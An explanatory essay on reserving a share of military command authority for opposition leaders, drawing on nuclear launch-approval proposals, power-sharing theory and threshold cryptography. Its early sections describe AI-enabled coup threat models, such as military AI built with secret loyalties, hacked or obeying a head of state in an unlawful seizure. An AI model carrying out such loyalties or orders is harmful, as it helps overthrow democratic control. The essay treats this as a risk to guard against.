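# Giving Opposition and Minority-Party Leaders a Share of Military Command Authority

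## What a share of military command is, and who counts as the opposition

In most democracies, the armed forces take their orders from an elected government controlled by one party or coalition. Parties out of power can question a military order, vote against funding it or campaign on it at the next election, but they have no part in issuing it. A command share is a formal part in authorizing a military order, such that the order may fail without the holder's consent. Giving command shares to opposition leaders is meant to prevent a one-party seizure, in which the governing party or its leader uses armed force to take or keep power unlawfully.

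The worry is greatest for automated forces, meaning weapons and support systems that carry out orders with few or no human soldiers involved. Nobody appears to have published a plan that gives opposition leaders a share of command over automated forces in particular. The arguments for and against come from related debates about who may order a nuclear launch, which members of the US Congress hear about covert action, how former enemies share an army after a civil war, and how artificial intelligence might make coups easier.

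### The ordinary chain of command

The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Orders go from the president to the secretary of defense, and then to the combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who each direct operations in one region or field. Congress declares war and raises and funds the forces, and the Senate confirms the secretary and the senior officers. But these powers mostly take effect over months and budget years, and none of them puts a member of Congress in the chain of command. The president can replace a secretary or general who balks at an order.

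In a parliamentary system, the executive is drawn from the legislature and depends on its support. Britain's king is commander in chief in name only; the prime minister and cabinet make the decisions, and the defence secretary and the chief of the defence staff carry them out. In Germany, the defence minister holds command in peacetime, and it passes to the chancellor if the country comes under armed attack and parliament declares a state of defence. A parliament can remove a prime minister with a vote of no confidence, which is easier than impeaching a president, but the vote requires a majority, which the governing side normally has.

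An outsider could have one of three levels of involvement in either chain. Suppose a government plans to move an armoured brigade into the capital during a disputed election. Under notification, the government tells the opposition leader about the order, perhaps only after the brigade has left its barracks. Under consultation, the government must ask for the opposition leader's view beforehand but may ignore it. Under concurrence, the brigade may not move until the opposition leader agrees.

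Only concurrence gives the opposition a share of command. US law already provides for notification of sensitive covert action, which the president may limit to the Gang of Eight, four congressional leaders from each party. In practice, the degrees can overlap. A leader who hears of an order early enough may be able to stop it through the courts or the press, and a government that will soon need the opposition's votes will be reluctant to ignore its advice.

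### Why automation raises the question

The older protection against one party seizing power is that it takes many people. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, the researcher Tom Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to guess what the rest will do and join the winning side. Plotters take radio stations and ministries largely to make their success look settled. On this account, a tenth of an army can prevail if the other nine tenths are unsure of one another and do nothing.

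Soldiers' guesses about each other also protect an established democracy. American soldiers are strongly attached to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who wanted their help in overturning it would be unlikely to get it.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. Their premise is that even dictators depend on other people, and that soldiers' reluctance to carry out unlawful orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. An AI system able to run robots that fully replace soldiers would remove that check, because whoever controlled the system's design would decide whom the force obeys.

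The paper gives several reasons why military robots might end up obeying the head of state. He is often already the formal head of the military, so he has a respectable reason to ask for their obedience. It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order, and commanders may not want machines that make such judgments. A crisis can also rush the process. In one scenario, an army buys robots amid rising tension with a rival power, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict.

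This does not require full automation of the armed forces. Forethought points to past coups that succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening. Davidson told Filan that 10% of the machines would likewise be enough if they were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. A safeguard that covers most of a force may therefore miss the small part that a plotter needs.

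The study describes three other ways to turn automated forces against a state: building secret loyalties into them, hacking them, and raising a new robot force in secret. A command share does little about any of these because they can bypass the approval process. It applies when a person entitled to give an order sends it through the proper channel.

### How far automation has gone

The whole argument depends on machines that can stand in for soldiers, which its proponents say would need AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025. The US military has not reached that point. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) drew on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American and Ukrainian specialists. He found that the forces' AI consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting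 and logistics. These tools have made American airstrikes in Iran much faster and more numerous, but drones still need significant involvement from their pilots. Unless there is a major war, he expects military culture, slow procurement and a weakened industrial base to hold back anything more ambitious.

The Pentagon is trying to go faster. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the country's military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the command was still taking shape, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

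The department counted more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems delivered during the year to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026, restating a department release). Over 24,000 of them are defences against enemy drones, about 1,300 are one-way attack drones, and around a hundred are unmanned boats and submarines.

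*Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which is meant to let a single operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. The Pentagon presents this as a way to reduce workload. It also means that stopping an order by refusing to carry it out would depend on one person instead of many.

Ukraine has gone furthest in actual combat. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes machines increasingly holding the front line in place of soldiers. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, says drones carry out about 95% of battlefield strikes, and he has called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This percentage doesn't measure autonomy, because a drone with a pilot at the controls still has a person who can refuse.

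Fewer reports describe strikes without a human in the loop. The Straits Times' opinion article *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) describes Hornet drones that hit targets around Mariupol in June without human intervention. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) relays a Ukrainian arms maker's account of a trial near Bakhmut in which drones autonomously attacked soldiers. Such cases are hard to count because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition, as Tan points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

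Most of this equipment would be of limited use to a president who wanted to stay in office by force. An attack drone can destroy a ministry, but a plotter in 2026 still needs people to occupy one, arrest a judge or guard a television station. However, the number of people needed for each weapon is falling, and rules about command take years to agree on.

### Splitting an order among several people

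Forethought proposes, among other remedies, a rule that control over military AI should be distributed so that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. It sketches two ways of doing this. The first keeps the present hierarchy and puts small groups of weapons under separate junior officers, so that a general can command a large force only through human subordinates. The second lets a large group of weapons act together but requires several high-ranking people to approve its orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might also be able to veto unlawful orders.

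The rule mentions officials, officers and courts, but not opposition leaders. Elsewhere, the study calls for legislators from all major parties to receive information about what AI systems can do and how their owners use them, and for representatives of every party to have access to AI that is good at strategy. These measures are closer to notification than to concurrence. Leaving opposition leaders out of the rule creates a gap, since a president appoints many of the high-ranking people whose approval it would require and can dismiss some of them at will. Several approvals from one administration may therefore be little more of a check than one.

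Approval by several people is a threshold rule, under which an order is valid only if a set number of share-holders approve it. Suppose that a president, a defence secretary and an opposition leader each hold one key, and any two keys make an order valid. The president can no longer act alone, but needs the opposition leader's approval only if the secretary refuses. If one of the three is dead or out of reach, the other two can still order the country's defence.

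As a side effect, the secretary and the opposition leader could together send an order that the president opposes, unless the rule also allows only the president to propose orders.

Requiring all three keys would give both the opposition leader and the secretary a veto. An enemy who cut off any one of the three keyholders would paralyse the force.

### Who counts as the opposition

Any such rule has to specify who gets a share of command, and "opposition leader" and "minority leader" can refer to different people. An opposition leader leads a major party that does not hold the executive. A minority leader leads the smaller party in a legislative chamber, which may be the president's own party.

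The distinction between opposition and minority parties hardly matters in a parliament with two large parties, because the one with fewer seats is normally out of government. In Britain, the Ministerial and other Salaries Act 1975 provides a salary for the Leader of the Opposition. It defines this person as the leader of the largest party opposed to the government in the House of Commons, and the Speaker decides doubtful cases. A British law on command shares could use the same definition.

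The United States has no such office, and the president's party can be the minority in Congress, as the latest elections have shown. Republicans will be the minority in both chambers for the last two years of Donald Trump's presidency, according to CNA's *Thune, Jordan emerge as Republican minority leaders for next US Congress* (2026). The Senate minority leader from January 2027 will be John Thune, who spoke of "working with President Trump" after his re-election as party leader, according to *What Trump has said of John Thune as Senate Minority Leader* (Skinner, 2026). The House minority leader will be Jim Jordan, who won the post by 106 votes to 73. *Jim Jordan elected House Minority Leader after GOP midterm losses* (Parry and Castro, 2026) calls him a longtime Trump ally. A statute that gave keys to "the minority leaders" would give both to the president's party just when the other party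 had most reason to want them.

A statute that defined the opposition as the party out of the White House would instead select the leaders of the new majority. House Democrats have nominated Hakeem Jeffries for speaker, and the floor vote is due on January 3 (Solender, 2026, *House Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker*). A speaker already has considerable power over the executive through legislation and money, so a key would add to other checks rather than be a defeated party's last protection. The speaker is also second in line for the presidency, after the vice president, which is awkward for someone who could block the president's orders in a war. The Gang of Eight includes members of both parties whoever is in power, so it avoids the problem of naming an opposition.

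Deciding who counts as the opposition is harder when there are more than two parties. After Germany's 2017 election, the two largest political blocs governed together and four parties sat in opposition. The largest of the four, the far-right Alternative for Germany, had 94 of 709 seats. A rule that favoured the biggest opposition party would have given a share of military command to a party with about 13% of parliament, even if the other three objected.

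After Sweden's 2022 election, it was unclear whether the Sweden Democrats counted as opposition. They kept the new government in office by agreement and had more seats than any party in the cabinet, but took no ministries. A definition based on who holds the executive would put them in opposition, even though they voted with the government. France has had presidents and prime ministers from rival parties, most recently from 1997 to 2002, so that each side held part of the executive. A law could give a key to every party above a certain size, but each additional key would add a veto. It could instead ask the opposition parties to choose one holder, which would work only if they could agree.

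## The case for giving opposition leaders a veto over military orders

A US president may order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. In 1975 the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by atomic scientists in 1945, proposed a change that would have come close to giving the opposition a veto. Under its proposal, the president would need the consent of congressional leaders to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a war.

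The Federation of American Scientists' *First Use Deserves More Than One Decision Maker* (1975) argues that a president should not decide alone to use nuclear weapons first when there is time for others to take part. A president whose country is under nuclear attack may have only minutes to respond, but one who is losing a conventional war has much longer. The Federation reasoned that such a president would be under unbearable pressure, might see a political advantage in risking everything, and might already have promised too much in speeches to decide freely. It insisted on a vote by people who do not work for the president, which ruled out simply adding more advisers.

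Two months later, the Federation of American Scientists' *How One Decision Maker Triggered the End of the World* (1975) opened with an imaginary history of a third world war, in which an exhausted president fires one nuclear weapon as a demonstration and loses the country. The same issue printed a draft resolution from the office of Alan Cranston, a Democratic senator from California. Unless another country had already used nuclear weapons, the president could not use them without the assent of a majority of a committee with 14 members:

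- two leaders from the House of Representatives, its Speaker and the head of its minority party;
- the leaders of both parties in the Senate;
- the chair and the ranking member, normally the senior member from the minority party, of the Senate and House committees on armed services, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, the House Committee on International Relations and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

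Congress could lift the restriction by declaring war and stating in the declaration that it was doing so.

The scientists presented their committee as a check by Congress on the president, but its membership also made it a check by one party on the other. The seats were paired, one for each party, so a president would have needed at least one vote from the other party to get a majority. One would have been enough, and it could have come from someone other than the opposition's leader, who would have had a vote but no personal veto.

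### How the committee would have worked

Nobody introduced the bill in the 1970s. Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, took it up again in an article for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. In *Common Ground*, Stone (1984) wrote that a launch order would pass through the secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. Whoever received it would ask the secretary of state to certify that the committee had voted in favour. Stone compared this to a two-key system at the top of the chain of command.

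According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Consultation on First Use* (1984), a president who wanted to ignore the committee would have to persuade both secretaries to break the law too. This is a weak safeguard against a one-party seizure of power, because the secretaries, who pass on the committee's answer, depend on the president for their jobs, unlike the committee's members. Automated forces might not need the secretaries, since their software could check for the committee's approval directly.

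The committee could only accept or oppose the president's recommendation to launch a nuclear strike. It could not propose a strike or press for one. Stone stressed this limit because some supporters of arms control feared that hawkish members of Congress would encourage first use. The limit would be just as useful in an opposition veto, because opposition leaders could block military action but only the elected government could start it.

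Stone also thought presidents might welcome the arrangement. John F. Kennedy reportedly told his brother Robert that he would have been impeached if he had not prevailed in the Cuban missile crisis. A president who preferred restraint could point to the committee's refusal and share the blame for it.

Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, defended the idea at a conference of lawyers in November 1985, recorded in *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986). He expected members of Congress to be less prone to groupthink than the officials who manage a war every day, because members answer to their own voters and see the war from further away. He conceded that they might reinforce a president's inclinations instead of moderating them, but he still wanted the president to weigh the decision with "people who don't work for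 him".

Stone and Frye were worried about bad judgement. If a president is tired, reckless or unwell, almost any independent colleague might notice, including one from the same party. But a one-party seizure of power is deliberate, and the president's party colleagues may expect to benefit from it. A check on it therefore has to come from someone independent of both the president and the president's party.

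### Keys for the vice president and the Speaker

*How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, 2018) proposed that every nuclear launch should require the agreement of the next two people in the presidential line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. Unlike the 1975 bill, the plan covers retaliation as well as first use.

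The president would still choose the target list and give the order. The Pentagon's command centre would send it to the launch crews only if both keyholders agreed. Each would approve or refuse the order without negotiating the details. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks people in the line of succession so that the military can reach a new president quickly, and the same system could connect the two keyholders. If an attack made them unreachable, authority would pass to the president and one other official, or to the president alone.

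In the 2018 version, the two officials would ask whether the president was mentally fit to give the order and whether the attack was lawful. A December 2019 fact sheet, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President’s Single-handed Authority*, adds that either official could refuse because a launch seemed unwise. This would give each official a share in military policy, beyond the somewhat judge-like role of refusing unlawful orders. An opposition veto against a seizure in principle needs only the power to refuse unlawful orders, though it would be hard to prove that a refusal had gone beyond that.

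Gronlund and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing people in the line of succession. First, these people have political legitimacy because the law already names them as future commanders in chief. Second, they would bring democratic input, because the Speaker is a member of Congress and at least one congressional leader would normally have to approve a launch. Third, they are independent because the president cannot dismiss either of them.

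Two security scholars, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, proposed a rival plan in which the secretary of defense would certify that an order for first use was authentic and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Gronlund and her colleagues objected that a president could fire both officials, and then their replacements, until someone agreed.

Their plan reached Congress three years later. On February 22, 2021, 31 House Democrats asked President Joe Biden to give up his sole authority over nuclear weapons, according to Snopes' *Did Dems Ask Biden To Relinquish Control of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021). Jimmy Panetta and Ted Lieu of California led the letter, and no Republican signed it. The letter listed possible replacements, including approval by officials in the line of succession, a declaration of war by Congress and certification by other officials. As quoted in The Washington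 Times (2021), it favoured the vice president and the Speaker because the president cannot remove either of them for disagreeing.

Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in *Dozens of House Democrats Call on Biden* (Beynon, 2021) that the worry was less about Biden than about Donald Trump "or another future Trump-like president". But when the Democrats wrote their letter, the vice president and the Speaker, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi, were both from Biden's party. Republicans also held both offices for the first two years of each of Trump's terms.

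The plan gives the opposition a key only when it controls the House. The opposition would hold one from January 2027 if the Democrats elect Hakeem Jeffries as Speaker. Under unified government, when one party holds the presidency and both chambers, that party would hold every key. Both keyholders might still refuse a reckless nuclear strike, but it would be harder for them to refuse an order that would keep their own party in power, particularly for a vice president who ran on the president's ticket.

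Reserving a key for the opposition leader would solve this problem, but it would weaken the argument from legitimacy. The leader of a party that lost the last election is not next in line for any office, so he or she would need some other claim to a part in military decisions.

### Lijphart's argument for minority vetoes

In the 1960s and 1970s, the political scientist Arend Lijphart studied how the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland had remained stable democracies although religion, language or ideology divided their people into separate camps. He attributed their stability to consociational power-sharing, in which rival communities govern jointly, with guaranteed posts and vetoes.

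*Conflict Management in Plural Societies* (Butenschøn, 1985) sets out the four elements of consociational democracy as Lijphart defined them in a 1977 book. The most important is a grand coalition, in which the leaders of all the significant communities govern together. A mutual veto lets each community block any important decision it opposes. Proportionality divides civil service jobs and public money among the communities according to their size. Segmental autonomy lets each community run the affairs that concern it alone, such as its schools.

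Lijphart (2012), in *Consensus Model of Democracy*, argues that majority rule can be dangerous in a deeply divided country because minorities who never get into power will feel excluded and may lose their loyalty to the regime. His example is Northern Ireland, where the Unionist party of the Protestant majority won every election for decades and the Catholic minority had no realistic chance of governing.

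Lijphart's mutual veto drew on the ideas of John C. Calhoun, a US vice president and senator from South Carolina who died in 1850. Calhoun wanted to replace simple majority rule with a "concurrent majority," in which each major interest in society would have to agree before the government could act on an important matter (Littlejohn, 2018, *John C. Calhoun, Prophet*). He was defending the slaveholding South, which shows that a minority can use a veto to protect an injustice.

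Lijphart took from him the idea that people who can protect themselves have less to fear from a common government. A minority that knows it can block a threatening decision feels secure, so it will seldom need to block anything. According to *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures* (Haymond, 2020), Lijphart expected two other restraints: each group would fear that its rivals would use their own vetoes in return, and leaders would want to avoid deadlock. Critics doubt that these restraints are strong enough, because a group that never accepted the shared government could use its veto to wreck it.

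### Whether the argument fits an ordinary opposition

In Lijphart's system, the communities that hold vetoes govern together, whereas an opposition leader is outside the government and hopes to replace it. Giving that leader a veto would therefore mean adopting a secondary part of the system without its main part, the grand coalition.

The difference between a coalition partner and an opposition leader matters most for their incentive to avoid deadlock. Voters can blame a coalition partner when the government gets nothing done, but they are more likely to blame the prime minister or president when an opposition leader blocks an order, especially a secret one. The opposition may then do well at the next election because the government looks weak.

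Fear of retaliation should discourage unreasonable vetoes more when parties take turns in office. A leader who refuses a reasonable order this year may have to ask a resentful opponent for consent in three years. The restraint is weaker for a small party that never expects to lead a government, or for a leader who is about to retire.

In notes on Lijphart's later work, the political scientist Brown records the standard reply to Lijphart's criticism of majority rule, which is that exclusion is probably not a serious problem if the minority has a realistic chance of becoming the majority. By that standard, the main opposition party in Britain or the United States does not need a veto, because it could win the next election. Butenschøn also notes that Lijphart considered power-sharing the only workable form of democracy in some divided societies, but not the best form in general.

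But a one-party seizure of power would prevent the next election or make it meaningless. A governing party that can send armed machines to close polling stations or arrest candidates can turn a temporary minority into a permanent one. The opposition doesn't need Lijphart's protection until that happens, and by then it is too late to provide it. This is a good reason to give the opposition a share in orders that could stop parties from alternating in power. It is a much weaker reason for a veto over a naval deployment or an air strike abroad, because the losing party can still campaign against the decision and reverse it later.

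Lijphart's own theory similarly limits the minority's veto to protecting its "vital interests", and Haymond recommends defining these interests narrowly so that the veto does not become an everyday political weapon. He also distinguishes between vetoes reserved for named ethnic groups and vetoes available to any group that wins enough seats. An opposition share is closer to the second kind, because elections decide who holds it. It would therefore avoid a common complaint about power-sharing after civil wars, which is that it fixes people's identities in the constitution.

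The political philosopher Brian Barry's warning is harder to answer. In Butenschøn's account, he argued that consociational government has a reasonable chance of working only where conflict between the communities is fairly mild, and that it may make civil war more likely where conflict is intense. A disputed election with armed forces on the move is about as intense as party conflict gets, so the opposition's veto would have to work when the habits of cooperation it depends on were weakest.

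### Horowitz's objection and the reply

Donald Horowitz, a political scientist and legal scholar at Duke University, has long been Lijphart's main opponent in a dispute over which leaders a constitution should help. In *Ethnic Power Sharing*, Horowitz (2014) contrasts Lijphart's coalition of all the antagonists who win seats in parliament with a coalition of moderates who agree before an election to work together. Moderates form such a coalition when they need votes from one another's communities, which gives them a reason to compromise.

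A party with a guaranteed post has much less reason to moderate. It will receive a share of power however it behaves, so its leaders can win support by promising to be tougher than their rivals within their own community. The objection to a reserved veto over military orders is that it could reward the opposition politician most determined to obstruct the government.

Supporters of power-sharing reply that hard-liners remain even if they are left out, and that they are often the people who can restart a conflict. Haymond notes that guarantees to the groups at the centre of a conflict can persuade them to accept a settlement. A check on the government would also be of little use if only politicians the government found agreeable could hold it, because the opponents it most dislikes are probably the ones it would arrest first.

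Horowitz's own main example partly supports this reply. In Malaysia, moderate Malay, Chinese and Indian parties formed an alliance in the 1950s because they needed one another's voters. Over the following decades, the Malay leadership redrew constituencies in its favour and enlarged the coalition. The Chinese parties remained members but lost much of their influence. Cooperation based on the need for votes lasts only as long as the majority needs them, and a governing party prepared to keep power by force no longer needs them.

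The objection is also less serious in a two-party system, where an opposition leader who wants to govern has to win over voters in the middle whether or not the post carries a veto. It is more serious in a parliament like Germany's after 2017, where most other parties refused to work with the largest opposition party.

Horowitz raises a separate doubt about whether majorities will ever agree to such guarantees. Seventy-eight countries in regions prone to ethnic conflict had serious incidents between 1980 and 2010, but only about 20 of them adopted any form of ethnic power-sharing in central government. Nine of these arrangements lasted, and he counts only four to six as reasonably successful. Majorities usually accept limits on their power when they are weak and try to escape them once they recover, as the Greek Cypriots did in 1963.

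He allows for an exception when nobody knows who will need protection. In 1978, Nigeria was leaving military rule after a civil war, and nobody could tell which group would be the next victim. Its leaders agreed that a winning presidential candidate must have support spread across two-thirds of the states. Parties that alternate in office are in a somewhat similar position, because each can expect to be in opposition before long. A share of command that took effect only after the next election might therefore appeal to both. A party that expects to win several elections in a row would have less reason to agree.

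### From automated forces to a reserved share

The argument for an opposition veto over automated forces can be put together from these writers' work, though none of them was discussing such forces and nobody seems to have published the whole argument.

Anyone who shares command authority must be free to say no, which rules out people the head of government can dismiss. A vice president or a Speaker is harder to dismiss but may belong to the same party and benefit from its success. A court could also hold a share, since judges may be independent of both the head of government and the governing party. But judges usually wait for someone to bring a case, and in many countries the governing party helps appoint them.

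Opposition leaders have a more direct reason to refuse. If the government sends armed machines to surround parliament or detain candidates, they and their colleagues are the likely targets. Refusing would protect their own freedom and their chance of winning office, so it would not depend on unusual courage or a careful reading of the law.

The law would therefore have to reserve a share of command authority for the opposition. That share should be only a power to refuse orders, as in Stone's committee, so that the opposition cannot use the forces to seize power itself. The weapons themselves must also reject any covered order that lacks the opposition's consent. The opposition leader would have little power if a loyal minister could certify that consent on the opposition's behalf or an engineer could switch off the requirement.

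The case depends mainly on opposition leaders using the veto selectively, refusing orders aimed at the government's rivals but agreeing to those that the country's defence requires. Self-interest makes it plausible that they would refuse orders against rivals. It is less certain that they would agree to necessary defence orders, because the main theoretical reason to expect this is Lijphart's account of restraint, which he developed by studying leaders who governed together.

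The two kinds of order may also look alike. A government planning a seizure would probably say that it was protecting the capital from rioters or terrorists, and sometimes the threat would be real. The opposition leader would have to decide quickly, relying largely on the government's information, and could get people killed by blocking a necessary deployment or give the governing party the forces it needed by approving the wrong one. The case for the veto is therefore strongest for armed deployments at home around an election or a transfer of power, when a seizure is most tempting and a delay of a few hours is less likely to lose a war.

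## How a reserved share would work: thresholds, covered orders and fallbacks

To reject an order that lacks the opposition's consent, automated weapons need proof of that consent that is very hard to forge. Cryptography can provide it by dividing a key, the secret number that makes an order valid, among several people.

### Dividing a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

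Shamir used a polynomial instead of padlocks. To let any k people out of n recover a secret number, he picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each person its value at a different x. Two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine the whole curve, including its value at zero. Someone with only k − 1 points learns nothing about the secret, because every possible value fits those points equally well.

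In the earlier example, any two of a president, a defence secretary and an opposition leader can approve an order, so k is 2 and the curve is a straight line. If the secret is 7 and the random slope is 3, the line is y = 7 + 3x. Shamir's arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 11. At x = 1, y is 10, so the president receives 10. At x = 2, y is 13, so the secretary receives the remainder, 2. At x = 3, y is 16, so the opposition leader receives 5.

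The president and the opposition leader can now combine their shares to find the secret. Going from the president's 10 to the opposition leader's 5 is a fall of 5, which in this arithmetic is the same as a rise of 6. A rise of 6 over two steps means a slope of 3, so one step back from 10 gives the secret, 7. The president alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Each secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one such line, so the president's share alone doesn't rule out any of them. A real key would be a number nearly 80 digits long.

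When k of n people must approve, n − k + 1 refusals block the order. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group, and he recommended choosing k and n so that a large enough minority can block an action but a single member cannot.

### Signing an order without assembling the key

Rebuilding a shared key is dangerous. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine reads cards from three executives, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Anyone who had tampered with the machine could copy the key the first time it was rebuilt, then sign cheques without the executives' consent. Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, conclude that people who share a signing key should sign with it jointly without rebuilding it.

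Threshold signatures make this possible. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In a threshold signature, each holder uses a share of the private key to compute part of the signature on a particular order, and software combines the parts. Brandão and Peralta (2026) explain in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that the private key never exists in one place. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies a scheme that needs only two rounds of messages.

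Each weapon would store the public key and nothing secret, so neither an enemy who captured a weapon nor the technicians who maintained it could use it to forge orders. The technicians might still be able to replace the public key with another.

According to *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025), a trusted dealer can create the key shares and hand them out, or the holders can generate them jointly, which is more secure but more complicated. An opposition leader should insist on joint generation, because a ministry that dealt the shares could keep the whole key.

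Weapons may stay in service for decades, so they also need signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. These signatures are harder to split among several signers. Porechna (2026) explains in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* that threshold signing is hard to do efficiently with standard hash-based signatures, and that threshold versions of the main alternative, lattice-based signatures, are still being researched. By autumn 2026, teams had submitted 60 preview papers on threshold schemes and related tools to NIST, including several on lattice signatures, but the agency had not yet set deadlines for full submissions.

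Porechna's own design, for companies that hold digital assets, avoids the problem by checking separately who approved an operation and whether enough people did. Each holder signs with an ordinary signature, which can be quantum-resistant. The holders' shares also produce a one-time seal for that operation, and the system checks both the signatures and the seal. A thief with enough signing keys but no shares could not make the seal. The signatures would also show a court which politicians had approved an order.

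### Requiring consent from both parties

Counting approvals does not ensure that they come from different parties. The 14-member congressional committee proposed in 1975 would have split 7 to 7 when one party led both chambers. A president with a united party could then have sought the eighth vote from whichever member of the other party was easiest to persuade. If each of those seven members independently had a 10% chance of approving an unlawful order, the chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Adding more members from both parties would increase that chance.

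Raising the threshold to 11 would force the president to win over at least four of the other seven members. It would also let any four members block an order, even if all four were the president's allies. A more direct rule would count the parties separately and require, say, four approvals from each. An order could still pass with eight votes, but not with seven from one party and one from the other.

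*How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons 1990) calls such schemes "compartmented". Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons. His example was a treaty under which an action needs the approval of two members of an American team and two members of a Russian team, so extra American approvals cannot replace a missing Russian one.

Giving some people extra shares cannot produce the treaty's rule. Suppose the American and Russian teams have four members each, every member has a weight, and an action is valid once the participating members' weights reach a set total. Two separate groups, each with two Americans and two Russians, must both reach that total. If an American from one group trades places with a Russian from the other, the combined weight of the two groups is unchanged, so at least one group still reaches the total. But one group now has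 three Americans and one Russian, the other has one American and three Russians, and the treaty forbids both combinations.

The solution is to nest one scheme inside another by splitting the key into two numbers that add up to it, one for each side, and letting each side divide its number among its members under whatever threshold it likes. The blog plus/minus epsilon points out that nested thresholds can express any consent rule in which an extra approval never invalidates a valid order. In the simplest reserved share, the opposition leader would hold one of the two numbers alone.

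### How high to set the threshold

A higher threshold stops more unlawful orders but also more necessary ones. The table below illustrates this with invented probabilities for a body of eight, split 4 to 4 like the Gang of Eight. It assumes that the president's four allies approve everything and that the other four decide independently, each with a 0.1 chance of approving an unlawful order and a 0.9 chance of approving a necessary one.

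| Approvals required out of 8 | Approvals required from the other party | Chance that an unlawful order passes | Chance that a needed order passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.344 | 0.9999 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.052 | 0.996 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.0037 | 0.948 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.656 |

At a threshold of 5, an unlawful order fails only if all four members of the other party refuse it. The chance of that is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so the order has a 0.344 chance of passing. Raising the threshold to 6 removes most of this risk and blocks almost no additional needed orders. A threshold of 8 blocks about a third of needed orders and removes very little risk beyond what a threshold of 7 already does.

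These results depend heavily on the four members deciding independently, which members of a party seldom do. If all four follow their leader, they approve an unlawful order with probability 0.1 and a needed one with probability 0.9, whatever the threshold. Compared with the table, party discipline makes approval of an unlawful order less likely at the lowest threshold, because the president can no longer succeed by persuading just one member, but a thousand times more likely at the highest. The same thing happens without party discipline if all four rely on the same false intelligence from the government.

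Members may also hope that someone else will approve an unpopular order. Desmedt and Slinko model people who all benefit from an action but who each take on a burden, such as responsibility for deaths, if they help authorize it. In the stable outcomes, either just enough people take part to authorize the action or, if nobody can authorize it alone, nobody takes part. An opposition leader who alone holds a reserved share cannot leave the decision to a colleague, but may still prefer not to make it.

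A limit on resubmitting orders would help, because repeated requests would weaken any of these thresholds. If a government could submit the same unlawful order ten times, and the members judged it afresh each time, the government's chance of success at a threshold of 6 would rise from 5% to about 42%. Real members would probably remember their earlier answer, but a government could change the wording or wait for a more frightening day.

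### Which orders would need consent

An army could not function if it needed the opposition's approval for every movement, so the law would have to list which orders need approval, in terms that software can recognise.

Nuclear first use is the easiest order to define. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict it since at least 2017, according to Mulligan's *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*. The latest version, summarised in The Lobby News' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), covers a nuclear attack made without confirming that an enemy has already struck the United States or its allies with nuclear weapons, so the rule depends on one fact. A conventional air campaign is harder to define because it can involve hundreds of strikes. A share would have to cover the decision to begin the campaign, and someone would then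 have to decide when it had become a different campaign.

For deployments at home, where the case for a veto is strongest, the law could cover any order that sends armed machines out of their bases. A machine can check its position against a map, although someone could send it false location signals. The law would need exceptions for exercises and for moving equipment, perhaps by allowing machines to travel without ammunition.

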